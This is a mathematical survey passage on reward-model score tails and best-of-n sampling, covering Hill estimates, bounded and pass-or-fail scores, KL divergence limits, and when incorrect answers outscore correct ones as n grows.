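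The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, estimates 1/α from the highest scores in a sample. Sort the scores as x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ …, choose a number k, and compute

Hill estimate = average of log(x_i/x_(k+1)) for i = 1, …, k.

The logarithm of a Pareto score is exponential with mean 1/α, so its excess over any threshold also has mean 1/α. The estimate averages k such excesses. Its standard error is about 1/(α√k), or 10% of the true value when k = 100. Since the best k is unknown, analysts plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it is roughly constant.

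A single Hill estimate is weak evidence of a power law. Standard Gaussian scores give about 0.21 when k covers the top 5% of a large sample and 0.13 when it covers the top 1%, which could be mistaken for power laws with α near 5 and 8. The estimate also depends on where the score scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for reward models trained on comparisons between answers. Adding 10 to every Gaussian score lowers the top-1% estimate to about 0.03.

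Kwa and colleagues combined Hill plots with Q–Q plots, which plot the sorted scores against the quantiles of a reference distribution and give a straight line if the scores follow that distribution. Against exponential quantiles, the plot bends downward for a light tail and upward for a heavy one. They mainly studied Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model from 2023.

- On 16,000 sequences that Llama 2 7B-chat had generated, scores looked roughly Gaussian, the exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate never settled.
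- On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the upper tail was heavier than a Gaussian's and had one outlier. The Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its plot and fluctuated elsewhere. The authors considered this ambiguous but compatible with a light tail.

A smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B also gave nearly Gaussian scores on random tokens. The result for Llama's sequences matters most for best-of-n, because best-of-n samples its answers from a language model rather than from random tokens.

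Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the authors also searched for high-scoring inputs with an optimiser that repeatedly replaces tokens. The best input scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean score. Theorem 1 requires inputs whose scores are large relative to their negative log-probabilities. The authors found none, though they acknowledge that a stronger search might.

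### Newer measurements

Later work on stronger reward models also mostly suggests light tails, but not conclusively. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. The main body of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% closely followed the upper part of a Gaussian. This fit is useful for moderate n, but gives little information about scores that only one answer in 100,000 exceeds.

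Yano and colleagues had far larger samples, with 10,000 answers for each problem and six reward models. They fitted extreme value families to the scores of Pythia 12B's answers to mathematics problems and judged the fit reasonable. That supports using extreme value theory, but these families include the Fréchet law, so a good fit does not by itself exclude a power law.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found both light and heavy tails. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and use "heavy" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score near 1. They apply Hill's estimator to 1/(1 − r) instead of the reward r, so a large estimate is not evidence that r has a power-law tail. They warn that the estimate can vary widely with fewer than 50 samples.

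*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses toxicity scores instead of rewards to show how easily such estimates mislead. Zhou estimated the extreme value index γ, which equals 1/α for power laws, by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses over a threshold. Adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise γ by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts and 100 scores above the threshold, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

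Zhou's toxicity classifier gives probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The fits nevertheless gave γ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would imply a power law with α near 1. For one model, the estimate of γ was 1.21 above the 95th percentile and −1.01 above the 99th. After he converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates above the 99th percentile fell between −0.18 and 0.

By Zhou's formula, the standard error of γ is about (1 + γ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. The top 5% of the 30,000 scores from random tokens would give a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish α = 5 from a light tail if the fitted form holds above the threshold. Zhou observes that Kwa and colleagues used unnormalised rewards, so a ceiling did not distort their results. Zhou also notes that they did not fit this distribution or check whether its parameters were stable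 across thresholds.

### A finite set of inputs

Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many answers, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

The KL divergence needed for a given gain then depends on how far the power law extends. Suppose Pareto scores with α = 3 are capped at 1,000. The expected maximum at n = 1,000 falls by only 0.0005, because only one run in a million reaches the cap. A policy can still raise its expected score by 12.0 by returning capped answers 1.2% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.18 nats, but it can no longer achieve the same gain with arbitrarily small divergence by moving to higher thresholds.

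### One power-law draw in a thousand

A score distribution can look Gaussian in ordinary tests and still have a power-law tail. Suppose each score is drawn from a standard Gaussian with probability 0.999 and from the Pareto distribution with α = 3 with probability 0.001. The Pareto component raises the mean by only 0.0015 and the variance by only 0.2%.

At n = 1,000, 63% of runs contain at least one rare draw. But half of all rare draws score below 1.26, and the best Gaussian draw averages 3.24, so a rare draw seldom wins. The two components contribute equally to the tail where

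P(Gaussian score > x) × 0.999 = 0.001·x^(−3),

which happens at x ≈ 4.2. One draw in about 37,000 scores higher than this, and from around that n the rare component begins to govern the maximum. It supplies half of the winners at n ≈ 50,000.

| n | Expected maximum, Gaussian only | Expected maximum, with the rare component | Runs won by a rare draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.29 | 3% |
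| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 6.50 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 13.5 | over 99.9% |

A million draws contain about 1,000 rare ones, so the expected maximum is that of 1,000 pure Pareto draws. The Gaussian formula, fitted to results up to n = 1,000, would have an error of under 2% there but would give little more than a third of the true value at n = 1,000,000.

The crossover depends strongly on the size of the rare scores. If they started at 3 instead of 1, with the same α and the same frequency, the crossover would occur at n ≈ 570, well within the range of n that people use.

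In the original example, a sample of 30,000, like the larger one from Starling, would contain about 30 rare draws. The highest of them would typically score about 3.5, below the 4.1 expected of the highest Gaussian draw, so a Q–Q plot or a Hill plot would probably not reveal them.

A policy of the kind in Theorem 1 needs only a little more divergence to achieve the same gain when Pareto scores are rare. For a gain of 12.0 with t = 1,000, the divergence is 0.12 nats when every score is Pareto and 0.18 nats when only one in a thousand is. Best-of-n sampling can select a rare answer only after drawing it, whereas a trained policy can learn to produce it directly.

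## Bounded scores and scores summed over a long answer

When scores have an upper limit, the expected maximum approaches it as n grows, and the gain levels off. For uniform scores on [0, 1], the remaining gap is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks by a factor of about e for each additional nat of KL divergence. With pass-or-fail scores, the gain levels off sooner, and ties stop the true KL divergence from growing as well. A sum of many independent bounded parts also has an upper limit, but behaves almost like a Gaussian score until log n is comparable to the number of parts.

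### Continuous scores close to their limit

The highest of n uniform ranks has mean n/(n + 1), so this is also the expected maximum of scores uniform between 0 and 1. Other bounded distributions differ in how many answers score near the limit. Suppose the density at a small distance w below the limit is proportional to w^(a − 1), for some positive a. A single answer then lands within w of the limit with probability close to c·w^a, where c is a constant. The expected gap between the top score and the limit follows in three steps:

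1. Let V be 1 minus the rank of the winning answer. It exceeds v with probability (1 − v)^n, so for large n the product nV is close to a standard exponential variable E.
2. The gap G satisfies c·G^a ≈ V, so G ≈ (E/(cn))^(1/a).
3. The mean of E^(1/a) is Γ(1 + 1/a), and hence

expected gap ≈ Γ(1 + 1/a)·(cn)^(−1/a).

This is reversed-Weibull growth. If the probability that a score falls within w of the upper bound is exactly w^a for w between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the bound and the best of n scores is exactly Γ(n + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/a)/Γ(n + 1 + 1/a). Replacing 1/α with −1/a in the formula for power-law scores gives the same expression.

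| a | Gap for one answer | Gap at n = 100 | Gap at n = 1,000 | Increase in n that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (scores crowd near the limit) | 0.333 | 0.00019 | 0.000002 | 1.4 times |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.500 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 2 times |
| 2 (density falls linearly to zero) | 0.667 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.286 | 0.161 | 16 times |

For continuous scores n is close to e^(KL + 1), so

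expected gap ≈ Γ(1 + 1/a)·c^(−1/a)·e^(−(KL + 1)/a).

Each further nat multiplies the gap by e^(−1/a), which is 0.37 for uniform scores and 0.78 for a = 4.

*Whether or Where?* applies the same argument to gold reward. Suppose the reward model's ranking becomes uninformative at the very top, so that answers at rank 1 − w beat the average gold reward by an amount that shrinks like w^b. The selected answer then beats the average by about Γ(1 + b) times the excess at rank 1 − 1/n, so gold reward returns to its average as n grows. If gold reward is bounded and selection improves it at some n, then some finite n maximizes it.

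Yano and colleagues give the beta distribution as an example of a bounded score whose limit law is reversed Weibull. Some bounded scores approach their upper bound much more slowly. For example, a developer might convert a raw score x to 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. If x has an exponential tail of scale s, the gap between the best score and 1 shrinks like n^(−s), as in the table with a = 1/s. If x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gap shrinks roughly like exp(−σ√(2 log n)), which is slower than every power of n, and the limit law is Gumbel. With σ = 1 and mean 0, the gap is about 0.08 at n = 100 and about 0.02 at n = 10,000.

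### Why the square-root ceiling becomes loose

By Hoeffding's lemma, scores confined to an interval of length L are sub-Gaussian with parameter L/2. The proof uses the logarithm of the mean of e^(t(S − μ)) as a function of t. Its second derivative is the variance of the scores under the exponentially tilted policy, which is at most L²/4 because tilted scores stay inside the interval. The function and its first derivative are zero at t = 0, so integrating twice shows that the function is at most t²L²/8.

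The ceiling σ√(2KL) therefore becomes L√(KL/2). For scores between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5, the largest possible gain is 0.5. The ceiling exceeds that gain once the KL divergence is above half a nat, which is less than the divergence of best-of-4.

A sharper bound takes the limit into account. On the interval from 0 to 1, the straight line 1 − s + s·e^t lies above e^(ts), so the moment generating function is never larger than that of a pass-or-fail score with the same mean μ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then implies that raising the mean from μ to q requires a KL divergence of at least

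q·log(q/μ) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − μ)).

As q approaches 1, this approaches log(1/μ). Once KL exceeds log(1/μ), which is 0.69 nats when μ = 0.5, the bound only limits the mean to at most 1.

For one kind of bounded score, no policy with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher expected score than best-of-n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous scores without ties, best-of-n coincides with an exponentially tilted policy exactly when the score is a fixed limit minus an exponential variable. One such score is log u, where u is an answer's rank, scaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. Tilting multiplies the uniform density by u^t. After normalization, t = n − 1 gives n·u^(n − 1), the density of the highest rank among n answers.

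### Pass-or-fail scores

Unit tests and proof checkers often give an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If one answer passes with probability p, the best of n fails only when all n answers fail, so

expected maximum = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np). The chance of failure falls exponentially in n if the checker is always right.

The exponential rate applies to a single prompt. If the values of p across a benchmark's prompts are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The average falls more slowly because some prompts have very small p.

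Ties make the true KL divergence smaller than log n − (n − 1)/n. If the system breaks ties by attaching an independent uniform random number to each answer, the pairs of answer and number never tie, so the formula is exact for the pairs. The user sees only the answer, and dropping the number can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Its true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

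The same calculation works for any p. Selection raises the probability of passing from p to q = 1 − (1 − p)^n, but does not change the relative probabilities of the passing answers or of the failing ones. The KL divergence is therefore exactly

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

No policy can reach the pass rate q with a smaller divergence, so best-of-n is optimal for pass-or-fail scores. As n grows, the divergence approaches log(1/p), which is 2.30 nats for p = 0.1.

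| n (p = 0.1) | Expected maximum | True KL | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 2.26 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 2.30 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 2.30 | 5.91 |

Beyond about 50 answers, more samples change neither the score nor the policy much, but the formula's value doubles between n = 50 and n = 1,000. A plot of reward against the formula would therefore show a long flat stretch over which the policy barely changes. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves based on the formula understate how much reward best-of-n achieves for its true divergence.

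Sampling until an answer passes uses samples more efficiently than fixing n. With p = 0.1, it takes 10 answers on average and always ends with a pass, whereas best-of-10 passes 65% of the time. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate the resulting KL divergence, log(1/p), without knowing p. The estimate is the average of the harmonic number H_(M−1) over many runs, where M is the number of answers in a run and H_0 = 0. This works because M exceeds k with probability (1 − p)^k, and the sum of (1 − p)^k/k over all k ≥ 1 is log(1/p).

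### Repeated answers and coarse judges

The KL divergence also stops growing when the model has only a few likely answers. For L equally likely answers with different scores, Beirami and colleagues find that it levels off around n = L. If the top-scoring answer has probability ε, the formula eventually exceeds the true KL divergence by about log(nε) or more. They tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts including "What is the capital of France?". On prompts with little variety in their answers, the formula was well above the true value by around n = 20.

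An expected score that is flat up to n = 200 can still rise later. In another of their examples, the third-best, second-best and best answers have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The KL divergence flattens, then rises again around n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, when the next better answer starts to appear. The expected score can rise in the same steps.

Ties are common when a language model judges answers on a short scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's marks tied in 67% of pairwise comparisons, and its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. Ties were only one cause, because the marks also correlated weakly with quality within each prompt. In a best-of-2 test, the share captured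 rose from 21% to 61% when the judge compared the two answers directly instead of marking them separately.

The number of ties depends mainly on the scoring format. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared three judges on five formats and found that the format, not the judge, determined how often scores tied. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), raising the number of possible marks from 9 to 99 sharply reduced ties for most ways of extracting a single mark, but not when the judge's most likely mark was used.

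If a judge gives its top mark to a fifth of all answers, the best of 20 has that mark 99% of the time. Once an answer has the top mark, drawing more can only add ties, which are broken at random, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats.

### Adding up many independent parts

Some scores are sums, such as the number of items an answer satisfies on a checklist. If a score is the sum of m independent parts, each with mean μ and standard deviation s, then by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian with mean mμ and standard deviation s√m. For 100 parts that each score 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. The expected maximum of 1,000 Gaussian draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 66.2, compared with the exact value of 66.1.

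The central limit theorem is accurate near the centre of the distribution, but a large enough n moves the top score beyond that range. Large-deviation theory covers scores that far out. It studies the probability that an average of many random quantities lies a fixed distance from its mean. For a part with score R, define the rate function

I(x) = largest value over t of [tx − log(mean of e^(tR))].

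The probability that the average over m parts exceeds a level x above the mean is at most e^(−m·I(x)), and it decays at this exponential rate as m grows. The expected number of answers above x is therefore roughly n·e^(−m·I(x)), which passes 1 when

I(x) = (log n)/m.

The solution x is the approximate average score per part of the best answer. Near the mean, I(x) is close to (x − μ)²/(2s²), and solving for x gives the Gaussian formula mμ + s√(2m log n) for the sum. This approximation fails when log n is no longer small compared with m. For fair 0/1 parts,

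I(x) = log 2 + x·log x + (1 − x)·log(1 − x).

| n | log n | Exact expected maximum | Gaussian with exact gain | Leading Gaussian formula, 50 + 5√(2 log n) | Large-deviation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| 10^12 | 27.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| 5 × 10^21 | 50 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 100 | 95.2 |
| 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 | 69.3 | 99.6 | 107.7 | 108.9 | 100 |

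The leading Gaussian formula gives a score of 100, the highest possible, at log n = 50. A single answer satisfies all 100 parts with probability 2^(−100), so the chance that any of e^50 answers does so is about 4 in a billion. A perfect score becomes likely only near log n = 100·log 2, or 69.3, and by then both Gaussian columns are above 100.

At the sample counts people use, the Gaussian with its exact gain is a better approximation than the large-deviation level. At n = 1,000, the large-deviation level is more than 2 points too high because it leaves out the factor in front of the exponential, just as √(2 log n) leaves out its correction terms.

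The Gaussian estimate is less accurate when the parts are skewed. If each of the 100 parts succeeds with probability 0.1, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. At n = 1,000, the Gaussian estimate of the expected maximum is 19.7 and the exact value is 20.8, so the estimate understates the gain over the mean by about a tenth.

### When n grows exponentially with the length of the answer

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) models an answer as m symbols drawn independently from one distribution, with a reward that is the sum of bounded rewards for the symbols. It sets n = exp(mδ), so that log n amounts to a fixed δ per symbol. As m grows, the mix of symbols in the best answer converges to the mix under the exponentially tilted policy with a KL divergence of mδ. The expected reward per symbol converges to that policy's value, which is the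 highest possible at that divergence.

They prove that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, tends to zero. This is weaker than their conclusion that the policies are close in KL divergence, because the total divergence could still grow. The tilted policy also keeps the symbols independent, while best-of-n does not. Even so, in an example with three symbols, m = 10 and n of about 3, the average mix of symbols under best-of-n was already very close to that under the tilted policy.

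For long answers, the required n is impractically large. In the example with 100 fair parts, n = 1,000 gives δ = 0.069, but keeping the same δ for 1,000 parts would take 10^30 answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes this difficulty using the average score per part. When parts score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of one answer beating the mean by ε per part is at most e^(−2mε²). A gain of ε per part therefore requires n to grow exponentially in mε². For ε = 0.1, the bound e^(2mε²) is about 7 answers when m = 100 and 490 million when m = 1,000. Fair 0/1 parts actually need about 30 answers and 5 billion answers, respectively.

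The same paper compares this with choosing each part separately. If the system draws n candidates for each part and keeps the best, a part scored 0 or 1 with mean μ succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^n, whatever the length of the answer. With two candidates for each of 100 parts with μ = 1/2, the expected score is 75. Best-of-2 on whole answers generates the same amount of text but has an expected score of 52.8, and matching 75 would take more than 3 million whole answers.

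The higher score comes with a larger change to the model. Each part contributes 0.13 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 13.1, compared with at most 0.19 for best-of-2. The reward model must also score every part while the answer is unfinished, which can take a lot of compute. A compromise is to choose among blocks of several tokens. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches similar combinations of reward and KL divergence with an n about a tenth as large.

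### Memory between parts

The parts of a real answer depend on each other. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result of Yang and colleagues to a Markov chain, in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. A state can contain the last several tokens, and the reward is a sum of terms for neighbouring states. With n = exp(mδ), the best answer's average score converges to the largest value whose rate is at most δ. The rate function now measures how far the transition frequencies must depart from the reference policy's to produce a given average.

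Dependence between successive parts of an answer can greatly change the n required for a perfect score. Suppose each of the 100 fair parts has the same result as the one before it with probability 0.9. The mean score is still 50, but the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 15. An answer satisfies all 100 parts with probability 0.5 × 0.9^99, or about 1 in 68,000. A perfect score therefore becomes likely near log n = 11, compared with 69 when the parts are independent.

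Real answers also depend on choices that affect the whole text. For example, a model might choose a good approach half the time and a bad one otherwise, with each part succeeding with probability 0.7 under the good approach and 0.3 under the bad one. The average score is still 50, but the best of 1,000 answers now scores about 83 instead of 66. Most of the gain comes from finding the good approach, which takes only a few samples however long the answer is. The Markov result does not cover this case because it assumes that the chain can return to every state. Under that assumption, an early choice loses its influence over a long enough answer.

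The additive-reward assumption is also doubtful. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, and the score then depends on the worst step rather than the sum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* acknowledges that a language model's tokens are not independent and the reward is almost certainly not additive. Balasundaram and Rameshwar defend local rewards for narrower purposes, such as penalising repetition or controlling style. For a reward model that reads the whole answer, the number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to m, and a developer would have to measure how the spread of scores changes with length.

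## Correct and incorrect answers with different score spreads

On a problem with a checkable answer, best-of-n sampling succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above every incorrect one. If both groups have Gaussian scores, the difference in means determines whether selection helps at small n, but at very large n the top-scoring answer almost always comes from the group with the larger spread. If incorrect answers have the larger spread, a reward model that scores correct answers higher on average can therefore select a correct answer less often as n grows.

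Yano and colleagues analyse this contest with extreme value theory. If each answer is correct with probability p, a batch of n contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. These counts vary by only about √n, which rarely matters when n is large.

There is also an exact formula. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes all scores together by the distribution function H = pG_c + (1 − p)G_w, where G_c belongs to correct answers and G_w to incorrect ones. A correct answer with score x wins when the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so with g_c as the density of correct scores,

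success rate = integral of n·p·g_c(x)·H(x)^(n−1) over all x.

### Three regimes

Write the highest correct score as b_c + a_c·Z_c and the highest incorrect score as b_w + a_w·Z_w. The constants b and a are the centre and scale of each maximum, and Z_c and Z_w approximately follow fixed limit laws. The correct group wins when

(a_c/a_w)·Z_c − Z_w > −D, where D = (b_c − b_w)/a_w.

If a_c/a_w tends to a positive number, the left side settles into a fixed distribution and D determines the outcome:

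- If D tends to infinity, the success rate tends to 1.
- If D tends to minus infinity, the success rate tends to 0.
- If D tends to a finite number, the success rate tends to a value between 0 and 1.

If one scale becomes negligible compared with the other, the same argument works when we measure the gap between the centres in units of the larger scale.

For Gaussian scores with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw, b is about μ + σ√(2 log n) and a is about σ/√(2 log n). This gives

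D ≈ 2(σc/σw − 1)·log n + ((μc − μw)/σw)·√(2 log n).

The first term grows faster, so as n goes to infinity, the highest-scoring answer comes from the group with the larger spread, regardless of the groups' means. The means determine the outcome only when the spreads are equal.

Yano and colleagues expect the third regime to be very rare, because two Gaussian groups reach it only if their distributions are identical. It is easier to reach with other tails. If both groups have exponential tails of scale s and the correct scores are shifted up by Δ, the success rate tends to

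p·e^(Δ/s)/(p·e^(Δ/s) + 1 − p),

which is 45% for p = 0.1 and Δ = 2s. Coarse scores also lead to intermediate limits. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which uses whole-number scores from 0 to 6, proves that the success rate tends to the share of correct answers among those with the highest score that occurs.

*Whether or Where?* gives a criterion that needs no limit law. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score x is correct are p/(1 − p) times the density of correct scores at x divided by the density of incorrect scores at x. As x rises, the success rate tends to 1 if this ratio tends to infinity, to p if it tends to 1, and to 0 if it tends to 0.

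### Means at small n, spreads at large n

With two answers, the success rate is p² + 2p(1 − p)·w, where w is the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. This exceeds the single-answer rate p exactly when w is above 1/2. For Gaussian groups, w = Φ((μc − μw)/√(σc² + σw²)), so a second answer raises the success rate if correct answers have the higher mean score. Combining this condition with the limits gives four cases.

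| | Correct scores have the larger spread | Incorrect scores have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores have the higher mean | rises towards 1 | rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect scores have the higher mean | falls, then rises towards 1 | falls towards 0 |

A theorem in *Whether or Where?* rules out extra turns in the success rate between the first step and the limit. Knowing only the first step and the limit would not rule them out. Let C(u) be the probability that an answer at score rank u is correct. The (n+1)th answer changes the success rate by the integral of u^n·(1 − u) with respect to C, where u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first n answers ranks below u and the new one ranks above it.

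If C rises until rank u₀ and then falls, dividing the integral by u₀^n leaves its sign unchanged. After this division, as n grows, the contribution from the rising part shrinks and that from the falling part grows in magnitude, so once an extra answer stops raising the success rate, no later answer raises it. In general, the success rate cannot change direction more often than C. For two Gaussian groups with unequal spreads, the logarithm of the density ratio is quadratic in the score, so C changes direction once and the success rate does so at most once.

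### The crossover

Suppose correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread. To leading order, the two maxima are level when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover in Yano and colleagues:

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, a spread gap of 0.5 gives n* = e², or about 7, and a spread gap of 0.25 gives n* = e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the spread gap raises n* to the fourth power. The formula is also sensitive to estimation error. A spread gap of 0.25 measured as 0.225 would give an n* of about 19,000.

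The Gaussian correction terms move the crossover a long way. Let z = (μc − μw)/(σw − σc), which is 2 or 4 in these examples, and take p = 1/2. Each group then has about n/2 answers, and its top score lies near its 1 − 2/n quantile. The two quantiles are level when they lie z standard deviations above their means, which happens at

n = 2/(1 − Φ(z)).

This is 88 for z = 2 and 63,000 for z = 4. Since 1 − Φ(z) is roughly φ(z)/z, the leading formula is too low by a factor of about 5z.

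The table gives exact success rates for p = 1/2, μc − μw = 1 and σc = 1.

| n | σw = 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) | σw = 1.25 (n* ≈ 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 62% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 58% |

With the larger gap in spread, the success rate peaks at n = 5 and returns to 50%, where the two groups are equally likely to win, at about n = 63. With the smaller gap, it peaks near n = 30 and returns to 50% at about n = 47,000. In the second case, n* is about 100 times the n at the peak and a sixteenth of the n at which the success rate returns to 50%.

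The success rate peaks long before the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score. When μw = 0, μc = 1 and σw = 1.25, the ratio of correct to incorrect density is highest at a score of 2.78. Above that, the higher an answer scores, the less likely it is to be correct. About 2.5% of answers score above 2.78, so a batch of a few dozen often contains at least one. At n = 30 the highest correct score is still usually above the highest incorrect score, but sampling more answers reduces its lead.

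Changing p can remove the crossover. With p = 0.1 and σw = 1.25, an answer at the most favourable score has only a 25% chance of being correct, so best-of-n never selects a correct answer more than a quarter of the time. The success rate still rises from 10% to 24% near n = 50 and then declines. With p = 0.9, the typical maxima of the two groups are equal only at about n = 500 million. Yano and colleagues describe a version of the crossover equation that includes p, but they use the simpler formula because the correction barely changed accuracy in their tests.

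### Two convergence exponents

When correct scores have the larger spread, the failure rate tends to zero. Let r = σc/σw, which is above 1. The Gumbel approximation gives the rate in three steps:

1. The selection fails when Z_w exceeds r·Z_c + D.
2. A Gumbel variable exceeds a large t with probability close to e^(−t), so the failure rate is about e^(−D) times the mean of e^(−r·Z_c), which is Γ(1 + r).
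3. Since D is about 2(r − 1)·log n, the failure rate falls like n^(−2(r−1)), apart from factors that vary more slowly.

Counting incorrect answers in the tail gives a different exponent. The highest correct score is close to σc√(2 log n) for large n. Any given incorrect answer exceeds this score with probability about exp(−r²·log n), or n^(−r²). With n(1 − p) incorrect answers, the expected number that exceed it falls like n^(−(r²−1)).

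The two exponents are related by

r² − 1 = 2(r − 1) + (r − 1)².

The two results nearly agree when the spreads are similar, but at r = 2 they are 3 and 2. Exact values for r = 2, equal means and p = 1/2 show which is right.

| n | Exact failure rate | Gumbel formula, exponent 2 | Tail formula, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.0033% | 0.069% | 0.0078% |

Both formulas include their constants and logarithmic factors. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the exact failure rate falls by a factor of 288, an exponent of 2.5. The Gumbel formula has an exponent of 1.8 over this range and approaches 2 from below, so it cannot match the exact decline. The tail formula is also inaccurate at n = 100, but it improves as n grows.

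The Gumbel law describes the highest score among incorrect answers only within a few units of a_w around its centre. To cause a failure, that score has to reach about r times its usual height, which is 2(r − 1)·log n units above the centre, a distance that grows with n. The Gumbel approximation has an exponential tail, which holds the hazard rate at its value near the centre. The Gaussian hazard rate keeps rising with the score, so the true probability of such a high maximum is much smaller than the Gumbel law gives.

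Large-deviation theory corrects the Gumbel approximation. *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema* (2025) derives the rate x + x²/4, meaning that the maximum reaches r = 1 + x/2 times its usual size with a probability of roughly n^(−(x + x²/4)). In terms of r, the rate is r² − 1, while the Gumbel approximation gives only the linear term, x = 2(r − 1). *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (Vivo, 2015) had already shown that the Gumbel limit does not determine the rate for Gaussian scores.

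The limit law can give the right exponent for other tails. For two exponential groups with scale ratio r, it correctly gives r − 1 because their hazard rates are constant. For two power-law groups with tail indices α_c < α_w, it correctly gives α_w/α_c − 1 because the Fréchet law has the same power tail as the scores.

Yano and colleagues give the Gumbel exponent in their main text, note that the precise law has a different one, and derive that exponent, r² − 1, in their appendix. They also prove that the approximation changes the success rate by at most the sum of the errors in the two maxima's distribution functions. For Gaussian scores these errors are still a few percentage points at n = 1,000, so the bound is far too loose to confirm a failure rate of 0.003%.

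Convergence is even slower when the two spreads are equal. If correct scores are higher by Δ on average and both groups have standard deviation σ, the failure rate falls roughly like exp(−(Δ/σ)·√(2 log n)), which is slower than any negative power of n. *Whether or Where?* proves this rate for a pass-or-fail gold reward plus Gaussian error.

### Synthetic and real scores

Yano and colleagues simulated Gaussian groups with p = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and all four predicted shapes appeared. They report that n* matched the peak when the curve rose and then fell, although they define n* as a leading-order crossover, not the exact optimum. The exact rates above show that this match depends on the parameters. Their simulated accuracies also followed the Gumbel formula, but accuracy plots are a weak test of the exponent because failure rates of 0.07% and 0.003% both look like 100% accuracy.

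The real scores come from pools of 10,000 answers, one for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems are from the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K, the theorem-proving set MiniF2F and the programming set CodeContests. Four of the six reward models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The accuracy at each n is an estimate from 1,000 random subsamples.

The summary statistics cover each reward model on three combinations of dataset and answering model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. In the per-problem statistics, both were true in 71% of cases. If the scores were Gaussian, accuracy in those cases would fall to zero as n grows.

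Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising, from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192 with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and by less with three other reward models. One possible reason is that many crossovers lie beyond n = 8,192. Another is that variance includes spread below the mean, which does not affect the maximum. On GSM8K, the incorrect answers' scores were skewed towards low values for all six reward models, so their larger variance does not imply a heavier upper tail.

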